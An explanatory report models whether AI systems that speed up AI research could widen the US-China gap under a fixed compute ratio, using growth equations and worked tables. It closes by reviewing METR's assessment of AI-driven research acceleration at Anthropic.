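# Can AI that speeds up AI research turn a fixed compute lead into a growing one?

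## How could a fixed lead in computing power become a growing lead in AI?

Compute is the computing power, supplied by specialised chips in large data centres, that developers use to train AI models, run research experiments and operate finished models. American companies have several times as much of it as Chinese companies do, partly because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Some researchers and executives think the gap between the two countries' models could grow even if that ratio stayed the same. AI models now do part of the work of AI research, so the side with more compute can run more of them as researchers, and their discoveries then let it get more out of every chip it owns.

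The idea matters to American policy on chip exports. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 report from a firm that studies the Chinese economy, describes two camps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and many supporters of strict controls argue that the United States has limited time to use its compute lead. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and others who want looser controls see AI-assisted research as an ordinary step in the technology's development. Their underlying disagreement is about whether AI that builds better AI would give the frontrunner a decisive lead.

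### What developers do with compute

AI developers use computing power for training, experiments and inference. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Experiments are usually smaller runs that researchers use to test whether a new idea works before they commit a full training run to it. Inference is running the finished model, either for customers or for the developer's own staff.

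Outsiders know little about how companies divide their chips among the three uses. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Whitfill and Wu relied instead on a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024. These accounts are hard to reconcile, perhaps partly because nobody has drawn a firm line between a large experiment and a small training run.

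AI models get better in two ways, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. One way is to use more training compute, which gives smoothly better results even with the same methods. In his made-up but typical example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%.

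AI also improves through better software, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods. Amodei measures these improvements as "compute multipliers". A twofold multiplier, for example, lets a developer get the same performance for $5 million instead of $10 million. He reported that every frontier company regularly finds many multipliers of about 1.2-fold, some of about 2-fold and occasionally one of about 10-fold. In 2020 his team estimated the total gain from better algorithms at about 1.68-fold a year, and by early 2025 he guessed it was about 4-fold. Developers usually spend as much as before, or more, to get a smarter model.

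The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, points out in *Why America Wins* that better software can make up for a shortage of chips. The best-known example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks.

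### Effective compute

To put both sources of progress on one scale, researchers multiply them. Software efficiency, written S, is how much capability a developer gets from a unit of compute. Effective compute is compute times S. If the leader has k times the follower's compute, then

gap in effective compute = k × (S of the leader ÷ S of the follower).

If a leader has nine times as many chips as a follower and their software is equally efficient, the gap is 9-fold. If the leader's software is instead three times as efficient as the follower's, the gap is 27-fold, so the follower would need 27 times as many chips as it has now to match the leader with its current software.

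If both sides discover the same improvement and it doubles their efficiency, the leader goes from 9 units to 18 and the follower from 1 to 2, so the gap is still 9-fold. Epoch AI states this as the baseline for any argument about catching up or pulling away: if both sides benefit equally from an improvement, a ten-fold compute gap stays ten-fold. While k stays fixed, the gap can change only if one side's software improves faster than the other's.

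The single number S leaves out some detail. Certain innovations, such as the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so the same published idea can help the leader more than the follower. Models also have different strengths, and Amodei calls the scaling numbers a crude average. The average is good enough for the argument about a growing lead, which depends on whether the ratio rises or falls.

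### The loop, step by step

Suppose two developers have equal software, but one has nine times as much compute as the other. Each sets aside the same share of its chips to run AI models as researchers. The number of AI researchers a developer can run is the compute it sets aside for them, multiplied by S and divided by the compute one researcher needs. (Whitfill and Wu use the same expression, with A in place of S.) Because S is equal, the leader can run nine times as many. It can also train its models with more compute, so each of its AI researchers is probably more capable.

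These AI researchers and the human staff propose and test improvements. The leader also has nine times the compute for these experiments, so its software should improve faster, though not nine times faster, because research does not divide neatly among more and more workers. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a leading American company with about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. At that rate, if the follower doubled its software efficiency in a year, the leader's would rise about 3.7-fold. If nothing leaked, the leader's combined advantage in compute and software efficiency would grow from 3.5-fold to about 6.5-fold.

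A bigger laboratory would have this advantage even if people did all the research. AI researchers add a feedback loop, because better software lets a lab run more of them on the same chips. Suppose that over some period the leader doubles its efficiency while the follower improves by a factor of 1.5. The leader's effective compute is now 12 times the follower's (18 against 1.5). It still has only nine times the chips, but it starts the next round able to run 12 times as many AI researchers. The same gains in a second round would raise the ratio to 16, and the leader's gains might well be larger the second time, because its research workforce has grown by more.

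The follower also uses AI to speed up its research. If this feedback raised both sides' efficiency by the same factor, the gap would remain 9-fold however much progress they made. The leader pulls away only if its feedback loop runs faster and it keeps the results to itself. Whether the gap then grows by more or less with each round depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find, how far AI labour can make up for scarce experiments, and how much the follower can copy.

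The AI Futures Project doubts that a large software gap between the countries could last under ordinary conditions, because algorithmic secrets leak in every direction. This weakens the case for the loop. However, the project also notes that compute partly limits algorithmic progress, so a large pool of human talent is worth less without chips, which supports the loop.

Small versions of the loop already exist. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent that in 2025 found algorithmic improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. If the leader kept a 1% gain to itself, the gap in the example above would grow from 9 to about 9.1. The most extreme version of the loop is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help. Rhodium Group describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum rather than a threshold,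 and says that the full form is not yet possible but may be near.

### Two ways to measure a lead

People who argue about the AI race often switch between two measures without saying so. One is the ratio of effective compute, as above. The other is the lag: the time the follower needs to reach the level the leader has now. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, the conversion is

lag in months = 12 × log(gap) ÷ log(g).

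If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, a 9-fold gap puts the follower 12 months behind. If it grows 81-fold a year, the same gap puts the follower 6 months behind, because 9-fold growth takes half as long.

The two measures can thus move in opposite directions. If research feedback raises growth from 9-fold to 81-fold a year for both sides, and the gap in effective compute widens from 9-fold to 27-fold, the lag falls from 12 months to 9. Measured in time, the follower is catching up, even though the lead in effective compute has tripled. A steady lag can also mislead, because if it stayed at 12 months while growth rose to 81-fold a year, the gap would widen from 9-fold to 81-fold.

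The better measure depends on the use. Amodei measures the lead in time when he discusses safety. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, he imagined an America two years ahead that could use six months of its lead to make its models safe. Parrack asks how many AI workers each country could deploy in its economy and armed forces, which requires the ratio.

Published estimates of a compute advantage and the lead in time it gives seldom include the growth rate that connects them, but it can be calculated. In November 2025, Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, equated a 10-fold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. That fits growth of between 3-fold and 10-fold a year. A year later, Dan Wang's *America and China*, an essay in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, gave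 the United States roughly seven times China's compute and a lead of six to nine months. If the gap in effective compute were also 7-fold, effective compute would have to be growing between 13-fold and 49-fold a year, which may be too fast. It is more likely that Chinese developers have made up part of the chip shortage by other means, or that national totals are a poor guide to the compute used for any one model.

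Most published lags are measured backwards, as when Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 model to be close to American models seven to ten months older. The backward and forward measures agree when both sides grow at the same steady rate, but differ when growth is speeding up, which is the case the loop describes.

### Where the idea came from

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, described this loop long before the compute race. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and those could do the same in turn. His argument concerns machines and their makers in general, and does not by itself imply that one developer would pull ahead of another.

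In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky recast Good's argument as a question about how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He also asked whether an intelligence explosion would happen within one project or across many. A lead can grow without limit only if the explosion happens mostly within one project.

Amodei applied the idea to the United States and China a few days after DeepSeek released R1, when commentators were asking whether American export controls had failed. He argued that if China could not obtain millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models for a while. He said it was unclear whether that would last, but because AI can help make smarter AI, he thought it possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The sentence is widely quoted, usually without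 his caveat. Amodei heads a company that would gain from weaker Chinese competition, and he gives no model or estimate to support the claim.

Amodei expected the controls to widen the gap in chips, whereas the April 2026 essay from Epoch AI considers what could happen if the ratio stays fixed. Most of that essay is about whether developers with a tenth of the compute can keep up, but near the end it describes a "wildcard", which is that frontier companies can run more of the best models on their own research than competitors can. Epoch AI thought the benefit was perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. The gap in capability could then widen "even if the compute gap stays fixed".

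### How large is the compute lead?

Estimates from late 2026 put the ratio of American to Chinese compute between about 6 to 1 and 9 to 1, and an older round figure of 10 to 1 is still in use. These figures do not all measure the same thing. Wang's figure of 7 to 1 is the ratio of the two countries' compute capacity. Rhodium Group, whose scenarios start from a ratio of 6 or 7, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Parrack puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1. The tenfold figure in Alexander's post dates from 2025, and the one in Epoch AI's essay is based on company spending. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

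As a rough cross-check based on spending, Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, from September 2026, puts China's AI build-out at 15–20% of the American level, an American lead of between 5 and 7 to 1. But this figure covers new investment, not chips already running, and a dollar buys different amounts of computing in the two countries.

China's computing power is harder to count than America's because some of its chips arrived illegally. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags*, an article from the semiconductor analysts SemiAnalysis, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. An estimate that missed these chips would overstate the American lead.

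The loop may depend on the compute ratio between companies rather than countries, because companies do the research. Several American companies divide the American total among themselves and try to keep their discoveries from one another. This division is why Parrack can put the national advantage at 9 but the advantage of one leading American company over a Chinese counterpart at only 3.5. As long as the companies work separately, 3.5 is the better value of k.

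The ratio isn't fixed either. Wang thinks it is still growing, and Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 17. Holding k constant is a simplification meant to isolate one cause, like Whitfill and Wu's choice to hold everything constant except the quality of algorithms. If America's share of the chips grew and its models pulled further ahead, the extra chips might explain the whole change. With the ratio fixed, any growth in the gap between models has to come from software.

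## Under what conditions does the gap grow, settle or close?

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into better technology, and several recent papers apply it to AI systems that do AI research. Under this equation, if two developers have a fixed compute ratio, the gap in their effective compute can rise towards a limit, widen exponentially, or widen faster than exponentially. The outcome depends on how much AI labour contributes to research and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

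### The growth equation

Let g be the growth rate of software efficiency S at a given moment. The equation is

g = θ × R^λ × S^(−β).

R is research effort and θ is a constant that sets the units. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this form for technology in general, with the number of researchers as the effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an equivalent form for AI. Both come from a theory that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, in which progress requires more and more research as technology advances.

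The exponent λ measures how well research divides among many workers. People working on the same problem at once duplicate some of each other's efforts, so twice the effort gives less than twice the progress, and λ is below 1. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times the effort to go twice as fast. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes this value, rather than measuring it, in an economic model of a leading and a following country, and the value is convenient for examples.

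The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling software efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. Tadepalli points to easy gains that AI research has already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β. If research effort grows steadily, software efficiency doubles r times for every doubling of effort. With r = 1, efficiency doubles each time effort doubles, while with r = 0.5, effort has to quadruple to double efficiency.

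To find out what happens when AI does the research, R needs a formula of its own. AI research uses both labour and experiment compute. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) combines the two as

R = (AI labour)^α × (experiment compute)^(1 − α).

Here α is the weight of AI labour. With α = 0.5, doubling AI labour while keeping experiments fixed raises research effort by about 41%. This formula assumes that labour and experiments can replace each other to a moderate degree, and the results change if they cannot.

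A developer's AI labour is proportional to S × C, where C is its compute, and its experiment compute is proportional to C alone. Putting these in gives R = (S × C)^α × C^(1 − α), which simplifies to

R = S^α × C.

The feedback loop is the S^α in this formula. With α = 0, better software does nothing for research effort and there is no loop. With α = 1, every doubling of software efficiency doubles research effort. Substituting R into the growth equation gives

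g = θ × C^λ × S^(αλ − β).

Better software now has two opposite effects on growth. It supplies more AI researchers, represented by αλ in the exponent, and it makes further ideas harder to find, represented by β. The first effect is larger when αλ exceeds β or, equivalently, when αr exceeds 1, since r = λ/β. Whitfill and Wu reach the same condition in other notation for the case of moderate substitution.

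Forethought expresses the balance through doubling times, with each doubling of software efficiency taking 2^(β − αλ) times as long as the one before. With full feedback and λ = 0.5, that factor is 1.41 when r = 0.5, so if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about 17 months. The second would take about 13 months with r = 0.8 and a little over 11 months with r = 1.2.

### The leader follows the same path faster

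Suppose the leader and the follower start with equally good software, have the same θ, λ, β and α, and learn nothing from each other. The only difference is that the leader has k times as much compute. The leader then passes through the same levels of software as the follower, but improves k^λ times as fast at each level.

With k = 9 and λ = 0.5, the leader moves three times as fast as the follower. After one year, the leader's software is as good as the follower's will be after three years, and after two years, as good as the follower's will be after six. In software alone, the follower falls another two years behind every year. This holds for any value of r, with or without a feedback loop.

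The values of r and α determine how much the software improves between year one and year three of the path. The improvement is modest if progress slows down along the way and may be enormous if progress speeds up, which is why the same compute lead can produce such different gaps.

Take first the case where αr is below 1, so that each doubling takes longer than the last. Call the difference between the two forces n, so that n = β − αλ, which is positive here. The growth equation then implies that S^n rises in a straight line over time:

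S^n = 1 + n × θ × C^λ × t.

(The 1 is the starting level of software, and t is time.) The leader's line has the same starting point but is k^λ times as steep. As time passes, the starting point matters less and less, and the ratio of the leader's S^n to the follower's approaches k^λ. The ratio of their software efficiencies therefore approaches k^(λ/n). Since λ/n equals r/(1 − αr), multiplying by the compute ratio k gives the limit for the gap in effective compute:

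gap → k^(1 + r/(1 − αr)).

Both developers keep improving in this case. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as fizzling out, meaning that the growth rate falls, but software efficiency can still rise without limit. The ratio between the two developers' software efficiency levels off even while the follower falls further behind in years, because each extra year brings a smaller proportional improvement.

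If αr equals exactly 1, the two effects of better software cancel. Growth then depends only on compute, and both developers improve exponentially, the leader at k^λ times the follower's rate. With k = 9 and λ = 0.5, the leader's software doubles three times for every doubling of the follower's. The gap therefore quadruples each time the follower's software doubles, and it grows without limit. Cunningham and colleagues call this case a knife-edge because a small change in either α or r would move αr above or below 1.

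When αr is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) illustrates this with a toy example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the example, the first doubling of a technology takes two years, the next takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point the technology has doubled infinitely many times.

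The growth equation behaves in the same way when αr exceeds 1. Software efficiency goes to infinity in a finite time, and the leader reaches that point in 1/k^λ of the time the follower needs. If the leader were three times as fast, it would reach that point in year 5 and the follower in year 15. In year 5, the ratio of its efficiency to the follower's would also be infinite.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen, and treats it as a sign that something outside the equation must take over before that date. The equation could still describe a large part of the growth until then. Its useful prediction is that the gap grows faster and faster for as long as αr stays above 1.

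### A ninefold compute lead

If the leader has nine times the follower's compute, the gap in effective compute starts at 9 and approaches the following limits, calculated from the formula.

| Returns to research (r) | No feedback (α = 0) | Half weight on AI labour (α = 0.5) | Full feedback (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27 | 39 | 81 |
| 0.8 | 52 | 168 | about 59,000 |
| 1.0 | 81 | 729 | no limit |
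| 1.2 | 126 | 6,561 | no limit |

Even in the column without feedback, r = 0.5 triples the gap from 9 to 27. So if one country's models pull ahead of another's while the compute ratio stays the same, the cause might be the extra experiments rather than AI speeding up research.

The no-feedback column probably overstates the leader's advantage, because it is calculated as if research effort were fully proportional to compute. That would be right if the leader also had nine times as many human researchers. If both sides had equally large and able human research staffs, and experiment compute had only half the weight in research, the limit with r = 0.5 would be about 16 instead of 27.

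The table also shows that AI can improve AI without producing a runaway lead. With r = 0.5, handing all of the research to AI raises the limit from 27 to 81 but does not remove it. I. J. Good thought that AI which improves AI would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not if ideas get harder to find or some input to research runs short. Even with r above 1, there is a limit if the weight of AI labour is low enough, as the middle column shows.

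However, the limit can be so high that it barely constrains the gap. With full feedback, increasing r from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the limit from 81 to about 59,000, and increasing r to 0.9 raises it to about 3.5 billion. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, and nobody can measure it to within 0.1, so any particular limit in this range deserves little weight.

The limit is also sensitive to k, because the formula raises k to a large power. With full feedback and r = 0.5, Parrack's company-level ratio of 3.5 gives a limit of about 12. With r = 0.8 it gives about 525, less than a hundredth of the limit for the national ratio of 9. Using the national ratio where the company ratio belongs can therefore overstate the eventual gap by a factor of a hundred.

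### How long does the gap take to open?

Calculating when the gap reaches its limit requires a starting speed. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast software efficiency has grown, including 3-fold a year for the main stage of training and between 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for the whole development process. Suppose the leader starts at 8-fold a year, or three doublings. With k = 9 and λ = 0.5, the follower then starts at one doubling a year. Suppose also that AI labour has its full weight from the first day, which is not true of any developer today.

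Running the equation forward from a gap of 9 gives these results.

| r (with α = 1) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 30 | 37 | 46 | 81 |
| 0.8 | 29 | 71 | 143 | 395 | about 59,000 |
| 1.0 | 36 | 144 | 576 | 9,216 | none |
| 1.2 | 43 | 340 | about 6,100 | about 4.7 billion | none |

If the starting speeds are about right, the four cases look much alike at first. After a year, the gap is between 21 and 43, depending on the case, and rough measurements could not show whether it would settle at 81 or grow without limit. After three years, there would be little doubt.

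The gap also approaches its limit slowly when the limit is high. With r = 0.8, it is still only about 1,700 after ten years, or 3% of its limit of 59,000. With r = 0.9, it reaches about 1,400 after five years, which is far below its limit of 3.5 billion but more than enough to matter. Although αr = 1 is a sharp mathematical threshold, crossing it changes little in the first few years, when cases with r slightly below 1 and slightly above 1 resemble each other more than either resembles the case with r = 0.5.

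The last figure in the bottom row should not be taken literally. With r = 1.2, the leader's first doubling takes just under four months and each later one is about 6% shorter, so its software efficiency becomes infinite after five years and nine months. The follower's becomes infinite after a little over 17 years. When the leader reaches that point, the follower has improved its software about 130-fold.

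A slower start would delay all these dates proportionally. If the leader's software began by improving 3-fold a year instead of 8-fold, everything in the table would take nearly twice as long.

Growing compute has the opposite effect. The ratio stays fixed as long as both sides expand their compute at the same rate. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research each year at a given level of software if λ = 0.5. If both sides grew like this, the gap after three years would be 59 instead of 37 with r = 0.5, and about 1,760 instead of 143 with r = 0.8. The limits would not change. Shared growth in compute moves both sides along the same path faster, but the leader still moves k^λ times as fast as the follower at any given point on it.

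### Does an early software lead last?

So far the leader's only advantage has been its chips. Amodei's argument about a durable advantage also raises the question of what happens to a lead in software. The equation gives a clear answer when two developers have equal compute but one starts with software twice as efficient.

If αr is below 1, the lead fades because the leader has already found the easier ideas and must now find harder ones than the follower. With full feedback, r = 0.5 and a follower that starts at one doubling a year, a twofold lead shrinks to about 1.3-fold after five years. In relative terms, the lead eventually disappears, even though the follower copies nothing.

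A twofold lead stays twofold if αr equals 1. It grows if αr is above 1, because the leader's extra AI researchers then matter more than the follower's easier problems. With r = 1.2, the lead grows to about 2.7-fold after five years. It explodes later, when the leader takes off about a year before the other developer.

A compute advantage is therefore more robust than a software advantage. It widens the gap in every case, though in some cases only up to a limit. A software advantage without extra chips lasts only if the feedback is strong enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the research. In the strong case, Ord similarly expects AI-assisted research to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind.

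### What happens if software reaches a ceiling?

Even in the third case, software probably cannot improve forever. Any given task must require some minimum amount of computation, and developers may run into practical limits well before reaching that minimum. Ord compares this to other compounding processes, whose early growth looks exponential but turns out to be the first part of an S-shaped curve.

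If both developers face the same ceiling on software efficiency, the gap must eventually shrink back to k. The leader reaches the ceiling first and stops improving, while the follower keeps improving until it gets there too. Their software is then equally efficient, and only the original ninefold difference in compute remains.

Suppose the ceiling is ten doublings away, about a thousandfold improvement, and that αr equals 1. At three doublings a year, the leader reaches it after three years and four months. The follower, at one doubling a year, has had only three and a third doublings by then, so the gap in effective compute peaks at about 914, roughly a hundred times its initial value of 9. The gap then halves every year and is back at 9 when the follower reaches the ceiling after ten years.

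With r = 1.2, the gap peaks higher and sooner, at about 1,380 after two and a half years, and the follower reaches the ceiling five years later. With r = 0.5, the ceiling hardly matters, because the leader needs almost 30 years to reach it and the gap by then is only 72. Strong feedback therefore produces the largest gap and also ends it soonest.

In these figures, progress continues at full strength until it reaches the ceiling, then stops abruptly. Forethought instead assumes that the returns to research, r, fall by the same amount with every doubling and reach zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and the first doubling takes the leader four months and the follower a year, the gap peaks at only about 230, a little over three years in, but closes much more slowly. It is still about 18 after 13 years, and the follower needs about 25 years to reach the ceiling. The follower spends a long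 time just below the leader because the last few doublings are very slow for both sides.

The ceiling's height matters more than its shape. Forethought guesses that it lies between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. Even at the bottom of that range, with αr equal to 1 and a hard stop, the gap would peak at 90,000 after nearly seven years and take another 13 years to close.

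A lower ceiling may apply to particular parts of the software. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that already runs at 50% efficiency and so can improve at most twofold. They also describe a process with two necessary steps, only one of which AI can speed up. If each step initially uses half the resources, speeding up that one can at most halve the total. A leader that made this entire gain before the follower made any would widen a ninefold gap to eighteenfold. The gap would return to ninefold when the follower caught up on the same step.

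Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in "growth spurts" because AI is likely to be much better at some parts of model development than at others. In a spurt, the conditions for accelerating progress may hold for a while and then fail. A gap that widened quickly for a year might therefore reflect one group of improvements that the follower had yet to make.

A large temporary gap could still have lasting effects. The equation leaves out anything the leader does with its advantage while the gap is large. A leader with hundreds of times the follower's effective compute for several years might use it to get more chips, sell more services or change the rules. If it did, k would no longer be 9 when the follower reached the ceiling.

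### Which assumptions matter most?

The analysis above assumes that no knowledge leaks, so the follower has to rediscover each improvement by itself. This assumption probably widens the gap more than any other. Gan's model adds a flow of knowledge from leader to follower that gets stronger as the gap widens. In the model's illustrative calibration, this flow accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Such a flow can hold the ratio steady even where the equation without leaks puts no limit on it.

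The projected gap also depends on the assumption that α stays the same as software improves. If AI labour cannot easily make up for scarce experiments, AI labour's weight falls as it becomes plentiful. Whitfill and Wu show that compute then limits total research effort, however many AI researchers a developer runs. The gap might still widen quickly before experiments ran short, but in the long run it would approach the limit in the no-feedback column, which is 27 or 52 rather than 81 or 59,000.

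Tadepalli doubts for a different reason that all AI labour can be treated as one quantity. In the simple equation, enough copies of a weak researcher can always replace a strong one. He finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute can do on tasks AI has mastered, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

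Self-sustaining acceleration in that model requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. When human tasks are the limit, the most a laboratory can achieve depends on its human staff and the share of tasks its AI can do, and extra compute adds little. A ninefold compute lead could then be worth much less than the simple equation implies, until AI took over the remaining tasks.

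The two sides may also differ in θ, the constant that covers everything that makes research more productive at a given level of effort, such as better researchers, better management or a better choice of problems. With k = 9 and λ = 0.5, a follower whose research was three times as productive would improve its software as fast as the leader, and the gap would stay at 9 in all three cases. Good management is unlikely to make a threefold difference, but a smaller one would still slow the divergence. The difference could equally favour the leader.

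The value of λ deserves similar caution, since it determines how much faster extra chips make the leader. If λ were 0.25 instead of 0.5, a ninefold compute lead would make the leader only about 1.7 times as fast. The gap would still approach the same limit if r stayed the same, but it would take longer to open. People who agreed about r and the eventual gap could therefore still disagree about whether it would matter this decade.

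Delays that compute cannot shorten are another reason for caution. Ord's central result is that software efficiency cannot become infinite in finite time if each trip around the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each trip may bring a larger improvement than the last. A trip may include a long training run, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest current runs at three months or more. If both developers had to wait three months for each new model, the leader could not complete three generations while the follower completed one. Its advantage would have to come from larger improvements in each generation, and it would no longer follow the same path as the follower at three times the speed.

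Holding k constant leaves out a feedback loop in which better models bring in revenue, revenue buys chips, and chips produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues note that this already happens at individual firms. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes an economy-wide version of this loop and finds that it can help overcome diminishing returns to research. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the research in other sectors is enough for explosive growth within six years.

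This loop could turn a limited gap into an unlimited one, because a leader that earned more from better models could keep raising k. It is less clear that the follower would earn less. A government might pay for the follower's chips regardless of what its models earned, and the follower might earn plenty by selling slightly weaker models at a lower price.

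## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research today comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most advanced AI models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

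### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

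The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. A company can use a new model in its own research long before releasing it, so release dates are a poor guide to the pace of progress inside the company. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the assessment could place an unreleased model on the timeline by the day most employees got access to it. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

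METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If each point on the index stands for a fixed proportional gain in effective compute, this is like effective compute going from 9-fold growth a year to about 65-fold.

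The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR handled the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. With released models alone, he says, a sceptic could still see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model in spring 2026, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

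METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the lower estimate may be the misleading one. Both explanations concern measurement, so the difference between the estimates does not show how far Anthropic is pulling ahead of other developers.

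METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3, a wider range than the confidence interval. The wider range seems right, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in one trend on one index, and the index itself has problems. Models already get most questions right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves little room to tell strong models apart. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on such tasks matches progress in general.

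### Was it AI or more chips?

A developer that trained on many more chips would also improve its models faster, whether or not AI was helping with the research. Anthropic had the money to do this. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and pointed out that revenue pays for compute.

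But growth in compute can explain an acceleration only if compute grew faster than before. If Anthropic's training compute had quadrupled every year since 2024, it would have added the same amount to progress each year, and that growth would already be part of the historical rate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, which had Anthropic's internal figures for training compute, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

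That rules out one rival explanation, but several remain. Anthropic might have hired more or better researchers, or had a good idea that people would have found without AI. It might also have expanded its experiment compute faster than before. This last explanation would matter most for the argument about a growing lead, because a developer with more chips benefits from extra experiment compute even if AI does none of the research.

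METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors contributed more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The 80% estimate is based on interviews and internal data rather than an experiment, which would require comparing Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that did the same research without AI.

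In October, AI still mostly assisted human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", early results that made them think such contributions could come soon.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could list what it had seen only in general terms: intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

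The estimates of algorithmic progress are probably the greatest loss for the argument about a growing lead, because they directly concern software efficiency, the S in the growth equation. The published index combines software efficiency with the effect of larger training runs.

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, so the headline figure is its own, but outsiders cannot check how it got from the evidence to the conclusion. This matters more for the 80% than for the 1.9, because the 80% comes from a judgement about causes and the 1.9 from a trend in scores. Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

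There are also smaller reasons for caution. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

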